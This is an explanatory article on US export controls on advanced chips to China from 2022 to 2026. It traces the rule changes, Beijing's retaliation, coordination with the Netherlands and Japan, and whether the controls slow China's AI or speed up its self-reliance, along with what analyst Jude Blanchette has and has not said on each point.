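# Jude Blanchette on US Chip Export Controls Against China

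## Who Jude Blanchette is and what the chip controls do

Jude Blanchette directs the China Research Center at RAND, a US nonprofit research organisation, and has consistently studied how China's Communist Party leaders, above all Xi Jinping, make decisions. Blanchette became the centre's first director in December 2024, according to RAND's *Jude Blanchette Named Distinguished Tang Chair in China Research* (2024), after five years in the Freeman Chair in China Studies at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Blanchette previously worked at the Conference Board's China Center in Beijing and at the University of California, San Diego. Blanchette has a bachelor's degree in economics and a master's in modern Chinese studies, and wrote *China's New Red Guards*, a book on the return of Maoist radicalism.

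Since October 2022 the US government has restricted China's access to advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. Knowledge of Party politics helps explain how Xi interprets a foreign restriction, how much the leadership will sacrifice for self-reliance (its goal of replacing foreign technology with domestic technology), and whether it will retaliate. Estimating how many working chips a Chinese factory gets from a silicon wafer, or how far a Chinese AI model trails an American one, takes engineering knowledge and shipment data. Even a good forecast of what the Party wants is not enough to predict what a chipmaker in Shanghai will do. In a March 2023 podcast, transcribed in full in The China Project's *The United States’ China-centered existential crisis* (2023), Blanchette doubted that Xi steers every Chinese firm and said Beijing often does not know what its companies are doing.

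### Why AI needs advanced chips

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers. Training the model means adjusting those numbers repeatedly until its outputs improve, and running it means using them to process new data. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, and much of it can happen at the same time. An ordinary processor does a few calculations at once, while a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip first developed for video games, does thousands. That is why GPUs are, as Brookings puts it, critical to both training and running large models. "Compute" is the field's term for the total processing power available for this work.

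A large model needs far more than one GPU, so developers link thousands of them in a data centre, give each a share of the work, and have them swap results constantly. The speed of the links (the interconnect) therefore matters as well as the speed of each chip. Memory matters too, because a fast chip sits idle if its data arrives late. US officials have at different times written rules on calculating speed, interconnect and memory.

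Very few companies can supply what is needed to make such chips. A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain controlled by so few suppliers that denying access to it stops production. In CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, Gregory Allen, then a colleague of Blanchette's, identified four: AI chip designs, the software used to design the chips, chipmaking equipment, and the components inside that equipment. US firms dominated each. Allen cites a brokerage estimate that the American company Nvidia had about 95 percent of AI chip sales in China in 2022. One reason was CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, which customers lose if they switch to another maker.

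### Sullivan's change of aim

An export control requires a government licence before certain goods, software or know-how can be sold abroad. For years the United States used such controls to keep a relative lead in chips, aiming to stay a couple of generations ahead of China. As American technology advanced, American firms could sell China the previous generation.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, dropped that aim in a speech on 16 September 2022. He said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. The old limit rose as the technology advanced, but the new one can stay fixed while the best American chips improve, so the gap widens every year. An overview of the October rules on JD Supra, a legal publisher, includes another phrase from the period, which describes export controls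 as a "new strategic asset in the U.S. and allied toolkit", a tool for imposing costs on adversaries as well as for keeping a technological lead.

Around the start of September 2022, Nvidia and its rival AMD disclosed that the US government had restricted their sales of top AI chips to China. Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows the Chinese economy, saw the restrictions as a possible shift from blacklisting individual companies, which had left officials pursuing one spin-off after another, to controlling whole technologies.

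### The October 2022 controls

The full policy came on 7 October 2022. That day the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, issued two rules and summarised them in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The more important rule works in four ways.

A seller needs a licence to ship a chip to China if the chip performs at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchanges data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The data-exchange threshold exempts powerful chips meant for a single machine, such as a games console, but covers the ones that companies connect to train AI. Officials told sellers to expect a "presumption of denial", so the licence requirement is close to a ban in practice. It applies to every buyer in China, even an American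 company running a data centre there. Writing for CSIS, Allen explains why the government stopped trying to separate military from civilian customers. In 2015 the Obama administration barred Intel from selling its best Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres, but shell companies kept buying them, and one of those centres, at the National University of Defense Technology, built new supercomputers with the banned chips.

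It limits chipmaking equipment. Here the test is what the Chinese factory produces. A licence is necessary for goods going to a plant that makes any of the following:

- logic chips (the kind that calculate) with non-planar transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, where a lower number marks a newer generation;
- DRAM, or short-term memory, at 18 nanometres or less;
- NAND, or long-term storage, with 128 layers or more.

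Chinese-owned plants face the presumption of denial, while BIS decides case by case for plants owned by multinationals. The rule also covers parts and materials that a Chinese firm could use to build its own chipmaking equipment. Allen argued that the controls only make sense together. A ban on Nvidia's chips alone would shift Nvidia's customers to Chinese chip designers, who could use the revenue to catch up. The equipment limits are meant to stop those designers from getting advanced chips made in China.

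The controls limit help from US persons, a legal term that covers American citizens, permanent residents and companies. Without a licence, they may not support the development or production of chips at the restricted plants. This restriction matters because chipmaking machines need constant attention, and the supplier's engineers are often on site to advise, troubleshoot and repair.

The foreign direct product rule extends the controls to foreign goods made with US technology. If a Chinese company designs a powerful AI chip and orders it from a factory in Taiwan, the deal needs a US licence even though no American firm is party to it, because the factory uses American machines and the designers probably used American software. A factory that ignores this requirement risks losing its supply of American equipment. The controls are broader for 28 Chinese organisations that were already on the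 Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign parties subject to special licence requirements. Allen reads the controls as preventing these organisations from having chips of any kind made abroad.

The US controls still left one gap, because Dutch and Japanese firms also make advanced chipmaking equipment and could sell China machines that American firms no longer could. Washington wanted the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt their own controls to prevent such replacement sales, known in the trade as backfill.

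The limits on equipment took effect on 7 October, those on US persons on 12 October, and those on chips and supercomputers on 21 October. BIS added a temporary licence so that firms could keep making certain items in China for use elsewhere. Under the second rule of 7 October, if a host government keeps US officials from checking how a company uses American goods, BIS can put that company on a warning list after 60 days and start moving it to the Entity List after 60 more.

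Blanchette commented briefly on these controls in the March 2023 podcast, after the host, Kaiser Kuo, likened them to kneecapping a rival. Blanchette set the comparison aside and said there were probably parts of the administration's approach to agree with and parts not to, without specifying which. Later in the conversation, according to The China Project, Blanchette said the controls would hurt ordinary Chinese people's access to advanced medical technology, but granted that the fear of chips ending up in missiles can force hard choices. Blanchette had also co-hosted a podcast episode on the controls with Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, which CNAS's *Calling Check* (2023) dates to 21 February 2023. The summary from the United States Studies Centre, which co-produces the series, lists chokepoints, allies and Chinese retaliation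 among the topics but attributes no view on them to Blanchette.

### Later changes to the rules

Nvidia adapted to the first version of the controls by altering its A100 and H100 chips and selling them in China under new names (Fortune, 2023). The A800, the Chinese version of the A100, calculated just as fast, but Nvidia had cut its interconnect speed to 400 gigabytes a second, so it did not meet the second test and needed no licence.

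BIS closed that route with a revision on 17 October 2023 (CNAS, 2023). It replaced the interconnect test with a score for total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, and set the main limit at 4,800. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 4,992, as does the A800. A further test, of performance for a given chip area, stopped firms from getting around the limit with many small chips. No public comment by Blanchette on this revision has come to light, but this is weak evidence that he made none, since remarks on podcasts and panels are easy to miss. The same caveat applies to the later dates.

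The next large revision came on 2 December 2024. It extended the country-wide limits to high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, and updated the list of restricted chipmaking equipment, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. Blanchette was moving from CSIS to RAND that week, and he is not known to have commented on the change.

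In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration added the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. The rule would have exempted only 18 close allies from its complex restrictions, according to ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025). It never came into real use, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. Blanchette has no known comment on either decision.

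By then attention had moved to the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fit under the 2023 limits. Its processing score is about 2,400, half the threshold, but its fast memory makes it useful for running existing models. In April 2025 the government stopped exports of the H20 and AMD's MI308 to China. Nvidia said it would take a $5.5 billion charge, and Fortune (2025) reported that its shares fell almost 7 percent in after-hours trading. The ban lasted about three months, until the administration said in July that it would license H20 sales. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes that decision as an attempt to return to the sliding scale used before October 2022. There is no known comment by Blanchette on the ban or the reversal.

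In December 2025 President Trump went further and moved to allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200's processing score is more than six times the H20's and more than three times the limit BIS set in 2023. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, dated 2 December 2026, treats withdrawal of the licences as one possible future, so they were still in place a year later. No statement by Blanchette on the H200 has surfaced either.

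The most recent change targets remote access to chips. The earlier limits all applied to the movement of goods and know-how, so a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet, for example from a data centre in Malaysia, without importing anything. On 15 November 2026 BIS (2026) announced a rule against this, which took effect on 19 November. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Significant means a combined processing score above 12 million. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold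 is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that share their workload count as one.

The same rule requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. It also formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027. As far as is known, Blanchette has not commented on the rule.

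## How Beijing and US allies would react

Beijing can respond to an export control by retaliating against American firms, cutting off supplies they need, ignoring evasion by Chinese companies, or doing very little. Blanchette is not known to have predicted which response the October 2022 controls would bring. His 2023 remarks give reasons to expect each of these, but most clearly suggest retaliation against US partners, who are easier to hurt than the United States.

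### What Blanchette said in 2023

Blanchette and Michael Green, chief executive of the United States Studies Centre, co-hosted the Asia Chessboard podcast of 21 February 2023, recorded less than five months after the controls. Their guest was Emily Kilcrease, who had worked on trade and investment at the White House National Security Council and as deputy assistant US trade representative. According to the Centre's summary, they discussed how China might retaliate and the need for a multilateral approach that protects allies' own high-tech industries. They also discussed equipment chokepoints and the limits of US leverage over chip supply chains, including that this leverage lasts only while American firms keep innovating and investing. The summary does not attribute views to individual speakers, so it is not evidence of what Blanchette himself predicted.

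In a March 2023 podcast from The China Project, Blanchette was discussing Russia rather than chips when he suggested that a Chinese defence contractor might be dealing with Russian buyers for profit, without Beijing's knowledge. If the same holds for chips, traders could evade the controls without an order from Xi, because they can profit by buying restricted GPUs in one country and reselling them in China at a markup. Blanchette also said that Beijing often pursues two conflicting aims without understanding the trade-off between them. His example was the senior diplomat Wang Yi's visit to Moscow around the first anniversary of the invasion of Ukraine, while China was also courting European governments. If Beijing misjudges trade-offs over chips in the same way, it may retaliate even where retaliation hurts China more.

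The best support for expecting restraint is *The Illusion of Great-Power Competition*, an essay that Blanchette wrote for Foreign Affairs in July 2023 with Christopher Johnstone, then a CSIS colleague. They wrote that China depends on imported energy and on a financial system that the United States controls, and that it is far behind the United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and several European states in advanced chips. They expected these dependences to last for the foreseeable future. China therefore has a lot to lose by provoking its suppliers.

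But they also expected Beijing to punish smaller countries that criticise it in public, whereas they wrote that the United States "can withstand almost any type of pressure China can muster". That sentence is the closest Blanchette has come to a testable claim about retaliation.

### What Beijing did

Beijing did little in the first few months. In CSIS's *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls*, written in October 2022, Matthew Reynolds noted that the controls came just before the 20th Party Congress, China's most important political event. Beijing denounced "technological bullying", but it had few good options and, with the economy in trouble, little to gain from escalation. In December the South China Morning Post reported another possible reason, that officials and the heads of national chip companies disagreed over how to respond. In CSIS's *China’s New Strategy for Waging the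 Microchip Tech War*, Gregory Allen argued that the response looked muted partly because China had begun responding years earlier. He dates the decisive moment for China's leaders to April 2018, when the United States imposed severe export restrictions on ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company.

In the spring of 2023, China's internet regulator opened a security review of Micron, an American maker of memory chips. Fortune (2023) reported that in May the regulator said Micron's products carried security risks, gave no details, and banned them from computers that handle sensitive information. According to TIME, Micron was selling $3.3 billion of chips a year in China. In July, the magazine found no sign of a ban across the whole market.

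Beijing could replace Micron as a supplier because South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix could fill whatever part of its share Chinese firms could not. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Decoding Beijing's intentions behind Micron chip ban* suggests the ban may have been an attempt to set South Korean interests against American ones. Blanchette and Johnstone described similar pressure on partners two months later, but in their account Beijing would threaten to take business away, whereas here it was offering new business.

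In July 2023 China announced that it would require licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals that electronics makers use. China produces 98 percent of the world's primary gallium, and CSIS's *Beyond Rare Earths* describes the move as largely a warning shot. Beijing did not explicitly say it was responding to the chip controls, and the licence requirement covered exports to all countries, including US allies. Later that month a Chinese envoy said his government could not "sit idly by". According to the South China Morning Post's *Envoy warns China will ‘definitely’ respond to US tech curbs*, Jun Zhang, a geographer at the University of Toronto, thought Beijing had little left to retaliate with except the size of its market. Blanchette and Johnstone's essay mentions neither Micron nor the two metals.

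Zhang underestimated minerals as a means of retaliation. On 3 December 2024, the day after Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. CSIS's *China Imposes Its Most Stringent Critical Minerals Export Restrictions Yet* says this was the first time Beijing had aimed mineral restrictions at the United States alone, and the first time it had used them as a direct reply to technology controls. Still, the damage was limited because other supplies filled the gap, a problem Washington usually worries about with its own controls. According to the Takshashila Institution's *Sand Slipping Through Fingers*, American buyers got gallium from Japan, Germany and Canada, and replaced Chinese germanium through other suppliers, some domestic production and recycling.

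Rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets, gave Beijing more leverage, but their connection with chips is easy to overstate. China restricted seven of them on 4 April 2025 in retaliation for President Trump's tariffs, according to CSIS's *China’s New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*. The broader controls of 9 October 2025 are more relevant because they came ten days after the United States extended its export restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies, according to Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*. CSIS thought these controls were probably a negotiating tactic, and China suspended part of them for a year at a summit in Busan later that month.

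The pause did not last the year. On 22 June 2026 Beijing put two American rare-earth companies, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, on its export-control blacklist. FDD's *China Targets the U.S. Rare Earth Comeback* (2026) treats this as the end of the truce and notes that the two had received more federal money for rare-earth independence than any other firms, $550 million and $1.6 billion respectively. But blacklisting two companies is much narrower than restoring the October controls. It fits the pattern described in RSIS's *China's Strategic Design and Cautious Calibration of Rare Earth Leverage* (2026), in which Beijing adjusts the flow of rare earths and avoids steps it cannot reverse.

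Blanchette and Johnstone's confidence that the United States could withstand the pressure looks weaker after these episodes. The gallium case supports their view, but CSIS finds that China's mineral controls appear to have given it substantial leverage in trade and technology talks. In December 2026, Rhodium Group listed concern over Chinese retaliation among the reasons Washington may never fully commit to tighter controls. Blanchette has no known comment on any of the episodes, from Micron to the blacklisting, so it is unclear whether he would still stand by the sentence.

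Beijing has so far responded to the November 2026 rule on rented compute only with statements. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the rule went against common understandings between the two governments and promised "necessary measures" without naming any, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). In 2022, months passed between Beijing's denunciation and its first retaliation, so a few weeks without retaliation are weak evidence that none will come.

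Evasion is harder to date because nobody announces it. Rhodium Group identifies chip smuggling and unregulated remote access as two ways around the US controls. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian organisations to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. Rhodium also says Beijing is trying to do without American chips, even as Chinese developers rent them abroad. This is consistent with Blanchette's view that companies follow profit whatever the leadership prefers, though it does not rule out official help in particular cases.

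### Why the controls needed the Netherlands and Japan

The argument for working with allies starts from the fact that foreign companies control some of the chokepoints in chipmaking equipment. American, Dutch and Japanese firms together supply roughly 90 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment, according to TIME. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the latest photolithography scanners. Makers of the most advanced logic chips depend on these scanners, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon.

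Reynolds noted at CSIS that China is the largest market for the three main American equipment firms, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. If a Japanese firm fills an order that one of them had to refuse, the Chinese factory still gets its machine, and the American company loses revenue that it would have put into research.

So controls on such equipment last only if the other governments adopt them too. This argument is weaker for AI chips and chip-design software, because US firms were so far ahead in 2022 that few foreign rivals could have replaced them.

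Blanchette and Johnstone apply this reasoning explicitly to chips. They write that alignment with the Netherlands and Japan "was critical to the success" of the October 2022 controls, which therefore depended on the world's eighteenth-largest economy and on the compliance of a single private company. They make the point about backfill for investment rather than equipment, arguing that limits on investing in China's high-tech sectors will work, and will spare US firms losses, only if other countries impose similar ones.

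Blanchette and Johnstone mainly add an explanation of why allies hesitate. Even Japan, arguably the Asian country most worried about China, depends on the Chinese economy for its prosperity. Officials across the region welcome American firmness in private but keep quiet in public because they expect Beijing to retaliate if they speak out. Blanchette and Johnstone therefore want Washington to keep its list of controlled technologies short, since each addition makes the coalition harder to hold together. They also want it to offer allies something in return, above all better access to the US market. In the title of a chapter on South Korea in a CSIS collection (2023), Wonho Yeon similarly calls for "increased (but quiet)" coordination with the United States.

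The Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023 are a natural test of how US allies would react. The first Trump administration had already pressed the Dutch government into blocking sales to China of ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. When the Biden administration asked for more in late 2022, it met some resistance, and ASML's chief executive questioned the US rules, according to the South China Morning Post. Both governments nevertheless announced controls in March 2023. Japan's took effect in July and the Dutch ones in September, so American firms worked for nine to eleven months under limits that their Dutch and Japanese competitors did not fully share. The Dutch controls were not yet in force when Blanchette and Johnstone wrote about the success of the controls in the past tense.

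So allies did join the US chip controls, after most of a year. It is harder to say whether they joined because of American pressure or their own worries about China, since either would have led to the same result. Chen and Tozzi (2026) were still arguing in July 2026, in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, that the United States must rally its partners to keep chipmaking equipment from China. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*, on the December 2024 controls, describes Chinese retaliation as an effort to dissuade US partners from matching American controls.

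### Whether Washington can compel its allies

One reply is that Washington does not need its allies' consent. The foreign direct product rule lets it control foreign goods made with American technology. A Dutch or Japanese company whose machines depend on American parts or software would have to comply or risk losing those supplies, even if its own government objected.

US officials have relied on this threat, or at least on the expectation that allies would end up cooperating. The October 2023 revision was based on an assumption that partners and industry would resist at first but eventually align with the US, according to Rhodium Group's *All In*. The December 2024 revision went further, using the presence of American technology as grounds to extend US authority over foreign sales. Even so, Rhodium Group judged that its success "hinges on partner cooperation".

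A rule that covers foreign products because they use American technology gives foreign suppliers a reason to design products without it, and Rhodium Group noted in 2023 that others besides China were trying to do this. Beijing has also copied the method and now claims authority over some goods outside its borders. A company in a third country could receive conflicting orders from Washington and Beijing, and might not always follow Washington's. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) expects the success of both countries' controls to depend partly on whether they can win support from third countries.

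*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) compares the present effort with CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc, and concludes that getting allies to cooperate was hard then and is harder now. The allies traded far less with the Soviet Union than they do with China, so they had less to lose by cooperating.

Blanchette would not rely on persuasion alone. He and Johnstone thought chips worth "significant pressure on partner countries and commercial actors", but advised more flexibility on outbound investment. They do not discuss the foreign direct product rule, but an ally could fairly take "pressure" to include it. They oppose routinely making partners choose sides, because Beijing could then manoeuvre between them and the United States.

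The November 2026 rule applies to countries that should be the easiest to compel. Singapore, Malaysia and the others it names have few substitutes for Nvidia's best chips, so Washington can set terms for their data centres without first getting their agreement. Guo complained, according to Xinhua, that the United States interferes with normal trade between China and other countries, which seems to be an appeal to those governments as well as a protest to Washington.

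## Whether the controls slow China's AI or speed up its self-reliance

The chip controls could both slow China's AI and speed up its self-reliance. China could have less compute now than it would have had without them, while Chinese firms' own output of chips and chipmaking equipment grows faster than it otherwise would. Imports can fall overnight but take years to replace, so the same rule could leave China short of compute at first and better supplied later.

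A hypothetical example, not Blanchette's, shows how this could happen. Suppose that without controls, China would import 100 units of compute a year, and its own factories would make 10 units in the first year and increase output by 20 percent a year. With controls, imports fall to 20 units a year, but Chinese firms face less foreign competition and increase output by 60 percent a year, starting from the same 10 units.

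| Year | Supply without controls | Supply with controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 30 |
| 3 | 114 | 46 |
| 5 | 121 | 86 |
| 6 | 125 | 125 |
| 7 | 130 | 188 |

Annual supply is lower with the controls than without them for five years, about level in the sixth, and higher from the seventh. Chips last for several years, so cumulative supply matters too, and it doesn't become higher with the controls until the ninth year. These results depend heavily on the assumption that Chinese output grows by 60 percent. If it grew by 30 percent instead, the controls would still have sped up its growth, but annual supply wouldn't be higher with them until the twelfth year. Critics of the controls therefore need to show how much of Chinese chipmakers' growth the controls caused, not just that the chipmakers are growing, and nobody can observe how China would have done without the controls.

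### What Blanchette has said

Blanchette is not known to have said publicly whether the controls slow China's AI or speed up its self-reliance. He came closest to saying they slow it in the March 2023 podcast, where, according to The China Project, he spoke of "keeping China a generation behind on technology". He was raising an ethical concern about the harm to ordinary Chinese people, and he assumed the delay rather than arguing for it. The phrase also fits the older policy of a relative lead better than it fits Sullivan's new aim, so it is weak evidence of how far behind Blanchette thought the controls would leave China. His July 2023 essay with Johnstone is also closer to the view that the controls slow China, since they expected the country to depend on foreign chips for the foreseeable future.

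The Asia Chessboard episode with Kilcrease in February 2023 also covered how far Washington could use chokepoints to slow China's technological development, but the United States Studies Centre's summary doesn't include any speaker's answer. Kilcrease had answered the question a month earlier in War on the Rocks (2023). Kilcrease thought China undoubtedly could not recover in the short term by developing equivalent technology itself, but considered the strategy's long-term success "on much shakier ground", because chokepoints weaken over time and foreign firms have a commercial reason to replace the restricted supply. Kilcrease's view is close to the pattern in the table, but Blanchette may not have shared it.

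Blanchette's most useful remarks on whether the controls speed up China's self-reliance predate the controls. On 15 April 2021 he testified before a commission that advises Congress on China (his written statement is misdated 2020). *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2021) describes Beijing as running "a decade-long sprint, not a hundred-year marathon". Xi wanted technology to compete with the United States and to address domestic problems such as low productivity and an ageing population. Blanchette expected the campaign to produce some important technologies along with enormous waste. One of his examples was Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC), which committed a massive fraud in one of the fields that mattered most to Xi.

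Under questioning, Blanchette said that China's leadership can decide to lead the world in electric cars, but an electric car mechanic is essentially a computer programmer, and the state cannot will a generation of skilled workers into existence. He expected a significant shortage of them by 2030, which money could not quickly fix. He also said that China was not good at basic research, according to the hearing record, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *An Assessment of the CCP’s Economic Ambitions, Plans, and Metrics of Success* (2021). Both weaknesses would hold back domestic chipmakers, no matter how many orders they gained from the controls.

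Blanchette's view shows no sign of having changed between 2021 and 2023, and his view since then is unknown. No comments by him have surfaced on Huawei's 2023 phone or the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, both of which led others to ask whether the controls were failing.

### Self-reliance before October 2022

If Beijing was already doing all it could, the controls could not make it try harder. Blanchette's testimony is good evidence for this objection. He quoted a 2014 speech, given four years before the ZTE restrictions, in which Xi said that whoever moved first in scientific and technological innovation would gain the advantage. Blanchette also estimated that by 2021 China had about 1,800 government guidance funds, which pool state and private money to invest in strategic industries, including chips and AI.

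Later work by others supports this timing. Sam Bresnick writes in Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* that China's leaders identified advanced chips as a strategic weakness more than a decade ago. Blanchette's RAND colleagues DiPippo, Sine and Lenain (2026) describe in *China’s Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* a long shift under Xi from growth and catching up towards national security and self-reliance.

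Ling Chen, who testified beside Blanchette in 2021, argued that US pressure had changed how China pursued self-reliance. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, left a lot of room for advanced manufacturing, where China could use its existing supply chains to catch up quickly. As relations with Washington worsened, Chen said, the focus returned to the hardest core technologies. Local governments reportedly gave up lucrative real estate to put billions into chips. Chen concluded that cutting off supply chains might be counterproductive, which Blanchette did not.

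Chen's remarks came eighteen months before the October 2022 controls, so they are evidence about earlier US measures. They support the idea that foreign pressure can redirect a campaign already under way. They also mean that some of the growth since 2022 would have happened without the controls, because funding had already begun to shift.

That money did not always produce chips. Chen told the commission that the promoters of HSMC, a 100-billion-yuan project, had fooled both local officials and chipmaking experts. Chinese chip projects already had plenty of funding, so it is hard to see how the controls could have helped much by attracting more, but they could help by giving Chinese suppliers customers.

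### Whether orders moved to Chinese suppliers

In an October 2022 analysis for CSIS, Matthew Reynolds noted that Chinese chipmakers had long clearly preferred the best foreign equipment, despite Beijing's efforts to promote domestic brands. The controls took much of that choice away. Reynolds expected them to hobble China's competitiveness in the short to medium term, but he thought that in the long run they could send more revenue to Chinese toolmakers, which could spend it on innovation.

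Reynolds was a colleague of Blanchette's at CSIS, but there is no evidence that Blanchette shared the forecast. The forecast adds something missing from Blanchette's testimony, which is mostly about what the Chinese government promotes. If both are right, the controls had little effect on Xi's determination but considerably changed which suppliers Chinese factories buy from.

Orders did move, but not all of them went to Chinese firms. Reinsch and colleagues (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, found that the controls encourage China both to develop its own equipment and to buy more from third countries. Only the first makes China more self-reliant, since a factory that replaces an American machine with a Japanese one depends on foreign suppliers as much as before. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* reports that China has lost access to equipment it needs for next-generation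 chips but is investing more at home, and that American firms are losing market share.

In March 2023 the Chinese state reportedly put Huawei, the chipmaker SMIC and two equipment firms, AMEC and Naura, at the centre of a new self-reliance programme, according to CSIS.

By 2026 China's equipment makers had clearly improved, though accounts differ on how much. *The Chip War with China Is Failing* (2026), a commentary by Imran Khalid, cites an analysis that found the sector more mature than seemed plausible a few years earlier. Chiu (2026), in *Washington’s Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions*, writes that China has new versions of the hardest machines to replace, immersion lithography tools, but that they were not ready for production as of October. These tools print finer patterns by putting water between the lens and the silicon. Chiu adds that US and allied firms are speeding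 up China's progress by still servicing equipment there. If so, some of the progress that critics blame on the controls comes from gaps in them.

For AI chips, it is harder to tell whether US controls or Beijing shifted orders to Chinese suppliers, because Beijing has also restricted imports. In 2025 Chinese regulators banned purchases of the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, two Nvidia chips with reduced performance, ostensibly to promote domestic alternatives. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, offers another explanation, that Beijing was holding out for a better chip. President Trump had suggested selling China a version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip with 30 to 50 percent less performance, which would still have had roughly 12 to 17 times the H20's computing power.

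Either explanation casts doubt on the opening example's assumption that China would import freely without US controls. If Beijing would have limited Nvidia's sales anyway, the controls have reduced China's compute by less than it appears, and they have also helped Huawei less.

Chinese companies still want American chips. Alibaba and Tencent were reportedly pressing their government for access to the H200 in December 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Trump administration hoped that H200 sales would draw customers and revenue away from Chinese chipmakers. This would work if Beijing let companies buy freely, but Bresnick argues that Beijing wants both American chips and a stronger domestic industry, and its control over imports means it can reserve part of the market for Huawei.

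### Whether Chinese chips can replace the lost imports

Huawei is the best evidence that the controls speed up China's self-reliance. In 2019, TSMC made Huawei's Ascend 910 AI chip at a factory in Taiwan (ITIF 2025). That year, the first Trump administration cut Huawei off from US technology. The company seemed headed for irreversible decline, but it set out to do without American technology and made rapid progress, according to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*.

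In 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre chip made by SMIC. The phone showed that the October 2022 controls had not kept Chinese firms out of non-planar processes, which was one aim of the controls according to American Affairs' *A New Era for the Chinese Semiconductor Industry*.

China's ability to make such a chip doesn't mean it can make enough of them. CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip* reports that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said there was "no evidence" that China could produce the chip at scale. Her department wrote the controls, so she had an obvious reason to play the phone down. But ICLE, a US research group, quotes a later estimate that supports her. According to that estimate, the controls have held SMIC's 7-nanometre output to the low tens of thousands of wafers a month, instead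 of the hundreds of thousands originally planned. Comparing output with the plan probably overstates the controls' effect, since Chinese chip projects also miss their targets for other reasons.

Drawing on public estimates, the Carnegie Endowment reported in December 2025 that US firms would make at least 20 times as many AI chips as Chinese firms that year, adjusted for performance, and at least 50 times as many in 2026. If the 2026 forecast is about right, China's chip production could have sped up and still fallen further behind. For example, if Chinese output doubled that year, American output would have grown fivefold.

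Comparisons of single chips give a similar result. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, used public data and company roadmaps to estimate that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Huawei's Ascend 950PR still trailed Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. Either company could miss its roadmap. A developer can also make up for weak chips by linking more of them, but that takes more wafers, which SMIC has had trouble supplying.

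Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said that China is only "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the White House under Biden, rejects this in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* and sees signs that the controls are working. Neither is neutral, since Huang wanted to sell chips to China and McGuire served in the administration that restricted them, but the output figures support McGuire's view.

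The main evidence against a serious shortage comes from ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), which puts China at about a quarter of the world's computing capacity and the United States at 44 percent. These figures are compatible with Carnegie's ratios because ITIF measures what data centres already have, including imported chips, while Carnegie measures what each country's firms make in a year.

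ITIF and Carnegie disagree more directly about whether China has enough computing capacity. ITIF says China has a surplus after a surge in data centre construction. Carnegie says Chinese AI developers consistently name their inability to buy enough AI chips as the main thing holding them back. Much of the spare capacity may be unsuitable for training large models. The developers are probably the more reliable source on whether they have enough chips for that, even though they would benefit from looser controls.

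### DeepSeek and the gap between models

A shortage of chips does not produce an equal shortage of good models. Early in 2025 DeepSeek released models that reportedly cost a fraction as much as similar American ones, and some commentators concluded that the controls had backfired. RAND's *DeepSeek's Success Reveals the Need for Smarter U.S. Export Controls* (2025) reached a different conclusion, stated in its title. It presents the views of Blanchette's colleagues, not his own.

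DeepSeek's engineers used the H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. To compensate, they programmed 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip only to manage communication with other chips, according to ICLE. They did this programming at a lower level than CUDA.

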